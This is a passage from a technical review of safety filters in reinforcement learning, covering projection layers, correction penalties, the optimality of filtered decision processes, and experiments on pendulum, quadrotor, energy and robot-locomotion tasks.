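
The intervention counts are consistent with stuck proposals. In the energy task, the filter intervened an average of 22.99 times per episode, with a standard deviation of only 0.12, which suggests that it corrected almost every action. The quadrotor policies trained through the projection show the same pattern.

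Markgraf and colleagues conclude that a flat critic hinders learning only when the critic is perfect, but their own data suggest that an imperfect one can hinder it too. In their single-state test, a learned critic was flat enough to stop the policy from learning. On the full quadrotor task, the filter-in-environment version earned more reward but still triggered the filter 194 times per episode, so the critic's errors had not brought the policy's proposals into the safe set. Those errors may instead have helped by letting proposals move off corners, where the projection Jacobian is zero in every direction.

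A2C scored better than either version of TD3 on navigation and energy management, which is consistent with random policies keeping a signal that deterministic ones lose. But it did far worse than both on the pendulum, and on the quadrotor it was no better than TD3 trained through the projection. A2C and TD3 differ in much more than randomness, so the table cannot isolate the effect of randomness.

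The comparison is also limited because Markgraf and colleagues tuned each algorithm's learning settings without a filter, then used those settings for every arrangement. This treats the arrangements alike, but a learning rate that suits ordinary TD3 may not suit TD3 with a projection in its gradient. Penalties on the correction also change the ranking, often in favour of the filter-in-policy version.

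### The earlier robotics benchmark

Kasaura and colleagues had already compared the two arrangements in 2023, in the benchmark whose results with and without $M$ appeared earlier. They intended their version of TD3 with the filter in the environment as a simple baseline, and describe it as surprisingly effective.

Treating the filter as part of the environment did much better than the common shortcut of training the critic on executed actions but taking its gradient at the proposed action. On the Walker robot with positive power limited to 10, the average reward was 4,460 with the filter in the environment and 1,479 with the shortcut. Unlike the shortcut, treating the filter as part of the environment trains the critic on the same kind of action that the actor's update uses. The textbook's advice to train on executed actions is therefore incomplete, because it works only if the actor's update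 also evaluates the critic at the executed action.

The projection layer and the baseline were more evenly matched. Without penalties, Kasaura and colleagues could run both under the same conditions in eight cases:

| Task and constraint | Filter in the environment | Projection layer |
|---|---|---|
| Reacher, torques inside a small disc | 17.81 ± 0.33 | 19.12 ± 0.30 |
| Reacher, total power at most 0.3 | 18.17 ± 0.30 | 17.72 ± 0.42 |
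| Reacher, total power at most 1 | 17.32 ± 0.31 | 18.01 ± 0.18 |
| Reacher, total power at most 3 | 17.32 ± 0.36 | 16.48 ± 0.60 |
| Reacher, positive power at most 1 | 17.58 ± 0.28 | 17.54 ± 0.34 |
| HalfCheetah, total power at most 20 | 5826 ± 366 | 7053 ± 239 |
| Hopper, positive power at most 10 | 3193 ± 61 | 3154 ± 122 |
| Walker, positive power at most 10 | 3409 ± 267 | 2837 ± 431 |

The projection layer clearly outperformed the baseline in two cases, Reacher with the disc and HalfCheetah. The baseline's largest lead, on Walker, was not much larger than the uncertainty in the two averages.

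Kasaura and colleagues nevertheless concluded that projection layers do not outperform the simple baseline, partly because the layers are slow to run. The layer was too slow for the usual batch sizes on the three walking and running robots, so the last three rows use batches of 16. With its usual batch size of 100, the baseline scored 8,255 on HalfCheetah, higher than the layer's 7,053.

The baseline also worked with unmodified SAC, scoring 9,448 on HalfCheetah. Kasaura and colleagues thought combining SAC with a projection layer might not be feasible, because SAC's entropy bonus seemed to need the probability density of the executed action. Later methods avoid this by computing the bonus from the proposed action.

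The constraints may explain why the layer did relatively well in this benchmark and badly in three of Markgraf and colleagues' tasks. Zero torque satisfies every constraint in Kasaura and colleagues' benchmark, so a new policy whose outputs are near zero starts inside the safe action set and receives the full gradient. In the later study, the safe action set must also keep the system safe at future steps. When the quadrotor is drifting or the point is heading for an obstacle, the set may exclude the middle of the action range, so a new policy can start on the plateau. The scoring may also have contributed to the difference, since Kasaura and colleagues tested only the best policy from each run.

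## Can a policy trained under a filter still be optimal?

The filter's corrections affect what the policy learns, whether the filter is treated as part of the environment or part of the policy. A simpler approach is to leave the filter out of learning, find the best action, and then project it onto the safe action set. The executed action is then safe, but it may not be the best safe action.

### Projecting the best action afterwards

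Q-learning, a method without a separate actor, learns the value of every action in a state and picks the action with the highest value. Gros and colleagues show that projecting this action can miss the best safe one. For a version with numbers, take the robot at the wall, whose speed to the right must satisfy $u_1 \le 1$, and suppose that the value of its action is

$$q(u) = -\left[(u_1-3)^2 + (u_1-3)\,u_2 + u_2^2\right].$$

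The action $(3, 0)$ has the highest value, 0, but it is unsafe. The nearest safe action is $(1, 0)$, with a value of $-4$. But when $u_1 = 1$, the value is $-(4 - 2u_2 + u_2^2)$, which is highest at $u_2 = 1$, so the best safe action is $(1, 1)$, with a value of $-3$.

The product $(u_1-3)\,u_2$ causes the gap. It tilts the ellipses of equal value, so a robot that has to move more slowly to the right should also move faster forward. The projection, however, does not change the forward speed. Without the product term, $(1, 0)$ would be the best safe action.

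Training through the projection avoids this mistake. At $(1, 0)$ the value has a slope of 2 in the forward direction, which is parallel to the wall, so the projection Jacobian preserves the slope. The proposal moves from $(3, 0)$ to $(3, 1)$, and the robot executes $(1, 1)$.

For Q-learning, Gros and colleagues recommend optimizing over the safe action set directly. They minimize a cost; in terms of value, the rule is

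$$\bar u = \arg\max_v\ q(x, v) \quad \text{subject to} \quad s(x, v) \le 0.$$

They prove that choosing the safe action with the highest $q$ in each state gives the best safe policy if $q$ is exact for all safe actions. A better safe policy would have to choose a safe action with a higher value in some state, and no such action exists. The rule also ignores the values of unsafe actions, where a learned $q$ has no data and may peak because of extrapolation. Maximizing $q$ over all actions and then projecting the result onto the safe set could start from such a peak.

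The training target needs the same restriction. Q-learning moves its estimate towards the reward plus $\gamma$ times the highest action value in the next state. If the next state is the one in the example and the maximum covers all actions, the target uses 0, although no safe action there is worth more than $-3$. SARSA, a variant that uses the value of the action the system takes next, needs no change because that action is already safe.

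When $q$ is a neural network, maximizing it over the safe set can be a slow, non-convex problem. In *Curvature-Guided Safety Filters*, Lin and Xu (2026) keep the projection but weight its distance by the curvature of $q$. The earlier weighted filter used $R = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$ and sent $(3, 0)$ to $(1, 1)$. This matrix is the curvature of the cost $-q$ here, so the weighted projection finds the best safe action. For value functions that are not quadratic, Lin and Xu bound the remaining gap and give a condition under which their projection does better than the ordinary one. In a simulated quadrotor task, their projection lost less value than the ordinary one and kept the aircraft safe.

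In a *FAITH* experiment where a simulated car drives in circles, PPO's average episode return was 19.20 when it trained through the learned filter and 8.96 when it ignored the filter during training. A worse filter may explain some of this drop, since the filter learned from the task policy's data and the share of safe episodes also fell, from 100% to 98.4%.

### Small corrections now, large ones later

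Choosing the smallest correction at every step does not even minimize the total correction. *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go* (Autenrieb, Spiller and colleagues, 2026) simulates a quadrotor that a fixed controller steers towards a goal behind two spherical obstacles. A conventional barrier filter let the controller fly towards an obstacle as long as each action was safe, then made large corrections near it. The paper's own filter uses a neural network to estimate how much future correction each state will require, so it can change an action that is still safe to avoid larger changes later.

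Over 100 starting positions, the sum of squared corrections averaged 200.5 with the conventional filter and 101.3 with the paper's filter. Both filters kept every flight safe and brought it to the goal. A filter that planned 15 steps ahead reduced the average further, to 83.8, but took about 25 milliseconds per step instead of 3.3.

These numbers measure how much the filter interfered, not how well the quadrotor did its task. They also depend on the controller staying fixed. A policy that trains under the conventional filter can learn to turn early by itself, so the filter does not need to look ahead. The network of Autenrieb and colleagues estimates future corrections for one controller, so its estimates would become outdated as a policy changed during training.

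### The filtered decision process

Oh and colleagues ask whether a policy trained under a filter can do as well as the best policy that is always safe, meaning the one with the highest expected return among policies that, with probability 1, never enter a failure state. Much of safe reinforcement learning only limits the expected total cost of violations, a weaker requirement that allows occasional failures.

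Here $\Omega$ is the largest control invariant set without failure states, and $U_{\text{safe}}(x)$ is the set of actions at state $x$ that are certain to keep the system in $\Omega$. Oh and colleagues prove that no stationary policy (one whose rule does not change over time) can guarantee safety from a state outside $\Omega$. A policy that sometimes leaves $\Omega$ therefore risks failure, so limiting policies to $U_{\text{safe}}(x)$ does not rule out any policy that is always safe.

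The filtered decision process from the first section has $\Omega$ as its states and accepts any proposal. In symbols, its transition probabilities and rewards are

$$P_\Phi(x' \mid x, u) = P(x' \mid x, \Phi(x,u)), \qquad r_\Phi(x,u) = r(x, \Phi(x,u)).$$

The theorem of Oh and colleagues assumes that $\Omega$ is not empty, that every training episode starts inside it, and that rewards are bounded. The dynamics, rewards and filter must not change over time. The filter must also be perfect, so it outputs only safe actions and never changes a safe proposal. (There are also technical conditions that make the expected values well defined.)

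Under these assumptions, the theorem establishes three results. Training is safe whatever the learning algorithm does. An algorithm that converges on ordinary decision processes with bounded rewards also converges on the filtered one. If a policy's return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible in the filtered process, then running that policy through the same filter on the real system gives a return within $\varepsilon$ of the best safe policy's.

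The safety claim follows by induction, since every episode starts in $\Omega$ and every executed action keeps the state in $\Omega$. The filtered process is an ordinary decision process with bounded rewards, so an existing convergence proof still applies after replacing $P$ and $r$ with $P_\Phi$ and $r_\Phi$.

The optimality claim rests on the Bellman equation, which defines the optimal value of a state through the best action and the optimal value of the next state. For any candidate value function $V$,

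$$\sup_{u}\left\{ r(x,\Phi(x,u)) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[V(x') \mid x,\Phi(x,u)\right]\right\} = \sup_{v \in U_{\text{safe}}(x)}\left\{ r(x,v) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[V(x')\mid x,v\right]\right\}.$$

The left side is the update for the filtered process, and the right side is the update for the benchmark. They are equal because the filter outputs only safe actions and outputs any safe action the policy proposes, so its possible outputs are exactly the safe actions. Repeatedly applying this update to any bounded $V$ leads to the optimal values, so both problems have the same optimal values.

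Applying the filter to any policy in the filtered process gives a safe policy on the real system with the same return. The filter leaves every safe policy unchanged, so all safe policies are also available in the filtered process. In the example with the tilted ellipses, the proposals $(1, 1)$, $(3, 1)$ and $(30, 1)$ are all optimal, because the robot executes $(1, 1)$ each time.

Markgraf and colleagues use a similar argument to prove that the optimal values are the same whether the filter counts as part of the environment or part of the policy. Suppose a safe policy had a higher return than the best policy for the environment that includes the filter. For each safe action it takes, one could pick a proposal that projects to that action. These proposals would form a policy with the same return in the filtered environment, which is a contradiction.

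Their result compares two arrangements of the same filter. It holds even if the filter forbids useful safe actions, because this lowers the best achievable return equally in both arrangements. The theorem of Oh and colleagues instead compares the filtered optimum with the best that any safe policy could achieve, so it requires the filter to use the largest safe set.

*RECREG* (2026) extends the argument to shielding, in which a recovery policy overrides unsafe actions, for safety rules that a finite automaton can check. It proves that if rewards are non-negative and every unsafe action has a value of zero, no safe policy can beat the one that picks the permitted action with the highest value. *FAITH* applies the theorem to its own filtered training but notes that the guarantee does not cover the controller it deploys, because a learned filter is only approximately perfect.

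### What the assumptions exclude

For the theorem to apply, the disturbances must be bounded, which excludes some common noise models. If a Gaussian disturbance can push the state anywhere, however improbably, every action has some chance of leading to failure, so no action is safe in the required sense and $\Omega$ is empty.

The filter must also depend only on the current state and proposal. A predictive filter that sometimes follows the rest of an earlier plan breaks this rule, because the same proposal in the same state can lead to different executed actions. Adding the stored plan to the state would fix this. A filter that learns during training also breaks the rule, because the decision process changes with it. The filter in *FAITH*, for example, changes between policy updates.

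The requirement to leave safe actions unchanged is stronger than the optimality argument needs. The two sides of the Bellman equation agree whenever each safe action is the filter's output for some proposal. A filter that meets this condition could change safe proposals without lowering the optimum.

The theorem also compares the best possible policies of any form. When the policy is very simple, a filter can raise the best return it can achieve. Suppose a policy must propose the same speed everywhere, and the best speed is 3 at four metres from the wall and 1 at one metre, where the safety limit is also 1. With the filter, the policy can propose 3 and get the best speed in both places, because the filter lowers it to 1 at one metre. Without the filter, the policy would have to propose 1 or less everywhere to remain safe.

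### The cost of an over-cautious filter

If a filter forbids some safe actions, the maximum on the left side of the Bellman equation covers a smaller set, so it can fall but not rise. In the example with the tilted ellipses, tightening the limit on $u_1$ from 1 to 0.5 lowers the best value from $-3$ to about $-4.69$. No learning algorithm can recover this loss, because the better action never reaches the robot. The tighter limit would not lower the best value if the best action already satisfied it.

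Small losses can add up over time. If the cautious filter still allows an action in every state whose optimal value is within $\delta$ of the best, the optimal return can fall by as much as $\delta/(1-\gamma)$, which is $100\delta$ when $\gamma = 0.99$.

Barrier filters can be too restrictive even when they protect exactly the right set of states. The robot sets its velocity directly and can stop instantly, so it could safely approach the wall at any speed and stop just before it. The condition $u_1 \le \alpha(h)$ with $\alpha(h) = h$ slows it down much earlier. Moving from 1 metre to 10 centimetres from the wall takes at least $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$ seconds. With $\alpha(h) = 5h$, the minimum is only 0.46 seconds, and the robot still avoids the wall. If the task rewards quick arrival, the $\alpha$ chosen before training limits the return that any policy can achieve.

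But a steeper $\alpha$ is not always safe. In another experiment, *FAITH* used a point that moves along a line and must stay between $-1$ and 1, although its reward grows as it nears $-2$ or 2. Its acceleration cannot exceed 1. One barrier filter was exact, while the other ignored the acceleration limit and treated the velocity as freely adjustable. The table shows results for starting states from which the point could stay safe.

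| Controller | Average return | Safe episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Analytically optimal controller | −219.37 | 100% |
| PPO trained through the exact barrier | −219.40 | 100% |
| PPO trained through the simplified barrier, gain 0.5 | −241.39 | 99.95% |
| PPO trained through the simplified barrier, gain 3 | −187.46 | 0% |
| PPO trained through *FAITH*'s learned filter | −220.64 | 100% |

The gain is the slope of $\alpha$. At the low gain, the simplified filter lowered the return by about 22 points and still allowed a few violations. At the high gain, the return rose only because the point left the permitted range. The policy trained through the exact barrier came within 0.03 of the known optimum, which is the most direct experimental support for the theorem. But the system has only two state variables and one action, so both the filter and the optimum were easy to calculate.

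For larger systems, Oh and colleagues recommend training and deploying with the most permissive filter available. The same filter works for any task with the same dynamics and failure states. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains the filter itself by reinforcement learning. The filter receives a reward of 1 for each step inside the safe set and a large penalty for leaving it. The size of the filter's output measures how much it restricts the policy, so a further penalty on that size discourages unnecessary interference.

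### An optimum that training may not reach

A perfect filter preserves the best return, but the theorem does not guarantee that an algorithm will find a policy that achieves it. The optimality claim starts from a policy that is already within $\varepsilon$ of the best. The convergence claim applies only to algorithms that already have a convergence proof, such as tabular Q-learning, and only if the proof's other conditions, such as enough exploration, still hold when the filter is running.

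Convergence proofs for actor-critic methods typically show that the gradient approaches zero, not necessarily that the policy is the best one. The gradient is zero on the plateau where the robot's proposal stays at $(3, 2)$, although the best safe action is $(0.5, 2)$. An algorithm that stops there has converged in this sense. The theorem still holds, because the better policy exists in the filtered process.

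Markgraf and colleagues acknowledge that equal optimal values are of limited practical use, since training rarely finds an optimal policy when states and actions are continuous. With TD3, the two arrangements had the same optimum but ended with clearly different returns in three of the four tasks.

### The Safety Gymnasium experiments

Oh and colleagues tested their approach on Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated tasks. A car with two independently driven wheels had to stay inside a square wall. In the Goal task, it had to reach a fixed point and avoid four pillars. In the Circle task, it earned more reward for driving fast along a circle. The policy received 72 measurements in Goal and 40 in Circle, and it set the torques on the two wheels.

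An exact filter was out of reach for a system of this size, so they first trained a fallback policy and a safety value function by reinforcement learning. They then built two filters from these:

- The value-based filter blocks a proposed action when the learned safety value falls below a threshold.
- The rollout-based filter simulates the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback policy, and accepts the action only if the car comes almost to a stop without a violation.

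Both filters replace a rejected action with the fallback policy's action instead of the nearest safe one, so the experiments do not test projection. Neither filter is perfect in the theorem's sense. The value-based filter can accept unsafe actions or reject safe ones. The rollout-based filter is reliable because a stopped car is safe, but it rejects safe actions after which this particular fallback policy cannot stop in time.

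SAC trained the task policies under both filters. The baselines were SAC without a filter, with each episode ending at the first violation, and CPO (constrained policy optimization), which limits the expected cost of violations. Each method ran with five random seeds, for 100,000 steps in Goal and 150,000 in Circle.

| | Goal: violations in training | Goal: final return | Circle: violations in training | Circle: final return |
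|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, rollout-based filter | none | about the same as SAC | none | highest |
| SAC, value-based filter | fewer than both baselines | about the same as SAC | fewer than both baselines | about the same as SAC |
| SAC, no filter | second most | about the same as with filters | most | below the rollout-based filter |
| CPO | most | much lower within the budget | second most | very low within the budget |

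The violation counts cover only the training of the task policy. The fallback policy had already trained for two million steps in the simulator, 20 times the budget for Goal. Counting this way is reasonable for a robot whose filter comes from a simulator and whose task training happens on the real machine. But the filtered methods used far more data in total than the graphs of return against training steps show.

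CPO was also at a disadvantage within these budgets because it learns only from the current policy's data and its networks had 64 neurons per layer, compared with 256 for SAC. When Oh and colleagues trained it until it converged, its return matched the other methods in Goal. In Circle, its return was about the same as the value-based filter's and still lower than the rollout-based filter's.

The rollout-based filter also made learning faster in Circle. Oh and colleagues suggest that the reward for speed leads an untrained car into the wall, so blocking the actions that take it there leaves more useful data. In Goal, where the shortest path often avoids the obstacles anyway, the filter had little effect on learning speed.

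In Goal, the filters did not lower the return below that of unfiltered SAC. This fits the theorem but does not show that any of the policies was optimal, because the best safe return for this task is unknown. Matching unfiltered SAC is a weak test, since unfiltered SAC can itself fall short of the best safe return. In Circle, it levelled off below a return that the rollout-based filter reached with no violations.

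## Does penalizing the correction teach the policy the constraint?

A perfect filter keeps the best safe policy available, but a deterministic policy can still get stuck at a proposal such as $(3, 2)$, because all faster approaches to the wall earn the same return. The usual remedy is to penalize the correction. Proposals that lead to the same executed action then receive different penalties, so the gradient again has a component pointing towards the safe action set.

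### Three ways to charge for a correction

Markgraf and colleagues compare three designs. Each uses the squared length of the correction, multiplied by a weight $w$:

$$p(x,u) = w\,\|\bar u - u\|^2, \qquad \bar u = \Phi(x,u).$$

A reward penalty subtracts $p$ from the reward at every step. It suits filter-in-environment training, where the critic takes the proposed action as input and can learn that larger corrections reduce the return. It does not solve the problem for a deterministic policy in filter-in-policy training, because the critic's gradient still passes through $M$.

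A per-sample loss puts the penalty directly into the actor's update:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(x)\, M\, \nabla_{\bar u} q(x,\bar u) - \nabla_\theta\, p(x, \pi_\theta(x))\right].$$

For a Gaussian policy, Markgraf and colleagues apply this loss to the mean and its projection, not to the samples.

A penalty critic, their own proposal, is a second network that predicts the discounted sum of present and future penalties:

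$$q_{\text{pen}}(x,u) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k p(x_{t+k}, u_{t+k}) \,\Big|\, x_t = x,\ u_t = u\right].$$

It takes the proposed action as input, and its training target is $p(x,u) + \gamma\, q_{\text{pen}}(x', \pi_\theta(x'))$. The actor's update becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(x)\left(M\, \nabla_{\bar u} q(x,\bar u) - \nabla_u q_{\text{pen}}(x,u)\right)\right].$$

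Only the task part of the gradient passes through the projection. For A2C, whose critic takes only the state as input, the penalty critic is equivalent to a reward penalty.

### Earlier versions

Penalizing the correction is as old as projection layers. *OptLayer* (Pham et al.) scales the constraints so that their normals have length 1, measures how far the proposed action violates each one, and uses the length of the vector of violations as the cost. For a single linear constraint, this cost is the unsquared length of the correction.

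Pham and colleagues updated the policy twice on each batch. The first update used the proposed actions, with the violation cost subtracted from the reward. The second used the executed actions with the original reward, to make the policy more likely to choose the corrected actions. The simulated arm reached an average reward of 700 after 3,250 episodes, compared with 4,950 episodes when the policy was trained on the proposed actions without a penalty. Training time to that point fell from 8 hours 49 minutes to 5 hours 48 minutes. They did not test the penalty without the second update, so it is unclear which of the two helped. The second update also uses actions that the policy did not sample, which biases the gradient.

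Bhatia and colleagues moved the penalty from the reward to the actor's loss. They argued that a reward penalty reaches the actor only after the critic has learned it, whereas a loss term gives the actor a gradient immediately. They again summed the absolute violations without squaring them. With their approximate projection layer, they weighted this sum by 1,000 for ambulances and 10,000 for bicycles.

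Chen, Donti and colleagues (2021) introduced the squared-distance penalty in *Enforcing Policy Feasibility Constraints through Differentiable Projection for Energy Optimization*. They trained a heating controller with PPO through a projection layer and gave the penalty a weight of 10. They recommend including it unless the constraints are certain to be active at the best action. Heating a building is an example of this exception, since the cheapest action is to switch the heating off, which breaks the comfort limits. The best permitted action therefore lies on the boundary, and the projected gradient can find it.

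### The pull on a single proposal

For a convex safe set and ordinary distance, the slope of the squared penalty is simple:

$$\nabla_u\, p(x,u) = 2w\,(u - \bar u).$$

Moving the proposal also moves the executed action along the boundary, but this movement is perpendicular to the correction, so it doesn't affect the penalty's slope. The penalty therefore acts only in the normal direction, where $M$ removes the task's signal. At a corner, where $M = 0$, the penalty still pulls the proposal straight towards the executed action.

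In the earlier robot example, the speed towards the wall must satisfy $u_1 \le 1$, the best action is $(0.5, 2)$, and the proposal is stuck at $(3, 2)$. With $w = 1$ and a step size of 0.1, each update removes a fifth of the excess speed, so the excess falls from 2 to 1.6, then to 1.28, and is about 0.02 after 20 updates. Because the penalty's gradient shrinks with the excess, the proposal approaches $(1, 2)$ without crossing the limit. The robot executes $(1, 2)$ throughout, so its return does not improve. The penalty helps only by bringing the proposal close enough to the boundary that exploration noise in the parameters, momentum in the optimizer or an update from another state can move it inside.

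A very large weight can also make a step jump across. With $w = 6$, the first update takes $u_1$ from 3 to 0.6.

The gradient of an unsquared penalty, $w\|\bar u - u\|$, has magnitude $w$ however small the correction is. With $w = 1$, every update lowers $u_1$ by 0.1, so a proposal at 1.05 moves to 0.95, inside the safe set. The task critic's gradient then moves it to $(0.5, 2)$. If the best action is instead at $(2, 2)$, beyond the limit, the squared penalty moves the proposal smoothly to the best safe action. With the unsquared penalty, the proposal overshoots, the task critic's gradient pushes it back out, and $u_1$ oscillates around 1. The robot then sometimes drives slightly slower than it should, by an amount that depends on the step size.

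The choice of penalty also matters when an algorithm omits $M$ and applies the critic's slope at the executed action. With the optimum at $(2, 2)$, that slope pushes $u_1$ outward with force 2. A squared penalty balances this force at $u_1 = 1 + 1/w$, which is outside the limit for every finite weight $w$, while an unsquared penalty with $w > 2$ holds the proposal at the limit. More generally, *CSPO* (2026) explains that smooth penalties usually need an unlimited weight to reproduce a constrained optimum exactly, but some nonsmooth penalties need only a finite weight.

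In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (2026), the policy learns from the executed actions which actions are safe. A squared penalty on violations only refines its behaviour at the constraint boundary.

### Can a penalty lead into the interior?

Markgraf and colleagues argue that a per-sample loss can push a proposal only as far as the boundary, while a penalty critic can bring it inside. Their policy behaved this way in a single-state test. They also call the per-sample loss myopic because it ignores the corrections an action will cause later. The critic's longer horizon is a real difference, but it cannot explain why the proposal crossed the boundary in that test.

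Write $v_{\text{pen}}(x')$ for the discounted penalties expected from the next state on. The next state depends only on the executed action, so for an unsafe proposal the exact penalty critic has the slope

$$\nabla_u q_{\text{pen}}(x,u) = 2w\,(u - \bar u) + \gamma\, M\, \nabla_{\bar u}\, \mathbb{E}\left[v_{\text{pen}}(x') \mid x, \bar u\right].$$

The gradient of the future penalties passes through $M$, which removes its normal component. In the normal direction, the exact penalty critic therefore gives a gradient of the same size as the per-sample loss does, and this gradient also shrinks to zero at the boundary.

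A learned penalty critic is smoother than the exact one. For the robot's speed, the exact immediate penalty with $w = 1$ is zero up to 1 and $(u_1 - 1)^2$ beyond it. A quadratic fitted by least squares between $-1$ and 3 has a slope of $u_1 - 0.25$. At the limit, this slope is 0.75 instead of zero, so the proposal crosses into the safe set. There the task critic pushes the speed toward its best value of 0.5, and the two gradients balance nearby, at about 0.42. In the single-state test, the crossing probably came from the same kind of error. If so, a more accurate penalty critic would be less useful for moving proposals into the safe set.

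Penalizing future corrections as well as the current one affects what the policy learns about actions that are already safe. Suppose each step lasts one second, the speed limit equals the distance to the wall, and the policy proposes a speed of 3 everywhere. Four metres from the wall, the filter changes nothing, so the per-sample loss is zero. But the robot ends up one metre from the wall, where the filter cuts the next proposal from 3 to 1, for a penalty of $4w$. If the robot instead moves at a speed $v$ between 1 and 3 at four metres, the next penalty is $w(v-1)^2$, and later penalties don't depend on $v$. The penalty critic's slope at $v = 3$ is therefore $4\gamma w$, and the policy learns to slow down before the filter intervenes.

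That is useful if the robot should approach gently. If the task rewards quick arrival, the policy would do better to keep the speed of 3 at four metres and lower only the later proposal, which the per-sample loss encourages.

### The price of a penalty

In principle, a penalty need not reduce the return. A deterministic policy can avoid the penalty by proposing each safe action directly, so the best executed behaviour stays the same. The penalty only separates proposals that were equivalent before. In the example with the tilted ellipses, $(1,1)$, $(3,1)$ and $(30,1)$ were all optimal without a penalty, but only $(1,1)$ is optimal with one. If the policy can represent any rule and training is exact, the per-sample loss and the reward penalty have the same optimum, with no corrections, although Markgraf and colleagues write that the two aim at different optimal value functions. The objectives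 do differ for the imperfect policies that training passes through.

Random policies do pay a price, because some samples cross the boundary even when the mean is safe. For a Gaussian speed with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, a reward penalty pulls the mean inward with force

$$\frac{d}{d\mu}\, \mathbb{E}\left[w \max(0, u-1)^2\right] = 2w\, \mathbb{E}\left[\max(0, u-1)\right],$$

which is $0.80\,w\sigma$ when the mean is exactly at the limit. Suppose the reward is the executed speed. Without a penalty, the mean keeps rising and the average executed speed approaches 1. With $w = 1$ and $\sigma = 1$, the mean settles at 0.77 and the average executed speed is only 0.48. With $w = 10$, the mean falls to $-0.30$, so on average the robot backs away from the wall although its reward is for approaching it.

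If $\sigma$ is 0.1 and $w$ is 1, the average executed speed is 0.99, so a policy can avoid most of the loss of reward by becoming less random. But it then explores less, and the plateau returns. A per-sample loss on the mean avoids this trade-off because it is zero whenever the mean is safe.

A smooth critic can cause a similar loss of performance in a deterministic policy. If the best speed is 2, the task critic's outward slope at the limit is 2, while the fitted quadratic's inward slope is $0.75w$. With $w = 1$, the task slope is larger, so the robot still uses the full permitted speed. With $w = 3$, the penalty slope is larger and the proposal settles at 0.95, even though a speed of exactly 1 would need no correction.

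*FAITH* objects more broadly that penalizing unsafe behaviour makes safety and performance compete within the policy's optimization. When they favour opposite updates, progress on one can undo progress on the other. Pham and colleagues tested a low and a high collision penalty on a two-joint arm without a filter. With a penalty of 20 points, the arm went straight for the target and never learned to avoid the obstacle. With a penalty of 1,000, it stayed near its starting pose and ignored the targets. When a filter is used, a low penalty no longer endangers the robot, but a high one can still make its behaviour overly cautious.

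### The four tasks with remedies

Markgraf and colleagues added the remedies to their comparison of TD3 and A2C, trying weights of 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 2. The table shows TD3's mean return for each remedy at its best weight, which is given in brackets.

| Task | Filter in environment, no penalty | Reward penalty | Filter in policy, no penalty | Per-sample loss | Penalty critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
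| Pendulum | −11.52 | −13.23 (0.1) | −10.52 | −8.06 (0.1) | −7.47 (2) |
| Quadrotor | −49.43 | −42.81 (2) | −66.34 | −49.34 (2) | −44.34 (2) |
| Energy management | −16.11 | −18.71 (0.1) | −26.45 | −13.57 (1) | −12.59 (2) |
| Navigation | −34.20 | −32.73 (0.5) | −51.33 | −26.10 (0.5) | −31.02 (0.5) |

With the filter in the policy, both remedies improved TD3's return in all four tasks. The gains were largest where several runs had failed to converge without a remedy. In each task, at least one remedy also matched or beat the filter-in-environment version with a reward penalty, according to the study's significance tests. The comparison somewhat favours the remedies, because each was tried with four weights and the unpenalized versions were tried in only one configuration. The standard deviations are also large, from about 5 to 23 points, so the small differences in the table mean little.

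The reward penalty helped on the quadrotor and slightly in navigation, but it lowered TD3's return on the pendulum and in energy management at every weight. In energy management, the policy learned to avoid corrections, with interventions falling from 17.2 per episode to 3.1 at the lowest weight and to zero at the two highest, but its return got worse.

The reward penalty clearly helped A2C on the pendulum and the quadrotor but made little difference in energy management. In navigation, where A2C was already strong, the best result with a remedy was slightly worse than the result without one (−22.04 against −19.46). With a penalty weight of 2, the return fell to −56.06 and the filter intervened 100 times per episode instead of 57. A policy that had reduced its penalties would have triggered the filter less often, so the heavy penalty probably disrupted learning.

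The pendulum shows how much the design can matter:

| Weight | TD3, reward penalty | TD3, per-sample loss | A2C, reward penalty | A2C, per-sample loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −11.52 | −10.52 | −177.09 | −177.09 |
| 0.1 | −13.23 | −8.06 | −32.90 | −7.60 |
| 0.5 | −29.34 | −8.77 | −24.58 | −7.52 |
| 1 | −23.26 | −8.33 | −114.15 | −8.02 |
| 2 | −45.48 | −8.50 | −156.37 | −7.06 |

The per-sample loss worked about equally well at every weight, but large reward penalties badly hurt performance. Scale may be part of the reason. The pendulum's action ranges from −8 to 8, so if the penalty uses those units, a single correction of 4 subtracts 32 points at a weight of 2, which is more than TD3 without a penalty loses in a whole test episode. The critic then has to fit large penalties and small task rewards with one network. For A2C, the reward penalty also applies to samples that cross the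 boundary when the mean is safe, while the loss on the mean does not. Markgraf and colleagues conclude that reward penalties usually work better than the per-sample loss for A2C, but the pendulum is a large exception.

### When safety and the task agree

Markgraf and colleagues attribute the ranking of the two filter-in-policy remedies to where the best action lies. In the balancing tasks, safety and performance agree, and the best action is often well inside the safe action set. The penalty critic did better there because it can move proposals into the interior. In navigation, safety and performance conflict, and the best safe action usually lies on the boundary. A proposal just outside the boundary still leads to the right executed action, and the per-sample loss brings proposals that close without training a second critic.

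The intervention counts on the quadrotor support this account. At its best weight, the per-sample loss raised the return from −66 to −49 but reduced the filter's interventions only from 200 to about 193 per episode. This pattern would occur if proposals approached the boundary without crossing it. The penalty critic reduced the count to 135 and achieved a better return. The energy management results fit the account less well, because safety and performance agree only some of the time in that task. The penalty critic had the highest average return there too, but it led the per-sample loss by only one point.

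The benchmark of Kasaura and colleagues used unsquared penalties and found smaller effects, perhaps because untrained policies in its tasks start inside the safe set. Adding a penalty to TD3 with a projection layer raised the average reward in six of eight cases, but mostly by less than the uncertainty. The penalty helped most with the shortcut that takes the critic's gradient at the proposed action. With that shortcut, reward on the Walker robot with limited positive power rose from 1,479 to 4,694, probably because the penalty kept proposals near actions the critic had been trained on. The penalty did not always help SAC, whose reward fell from 18.78 to 15.82 under the tightest power limit on Reacher.

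### What the policy can observe

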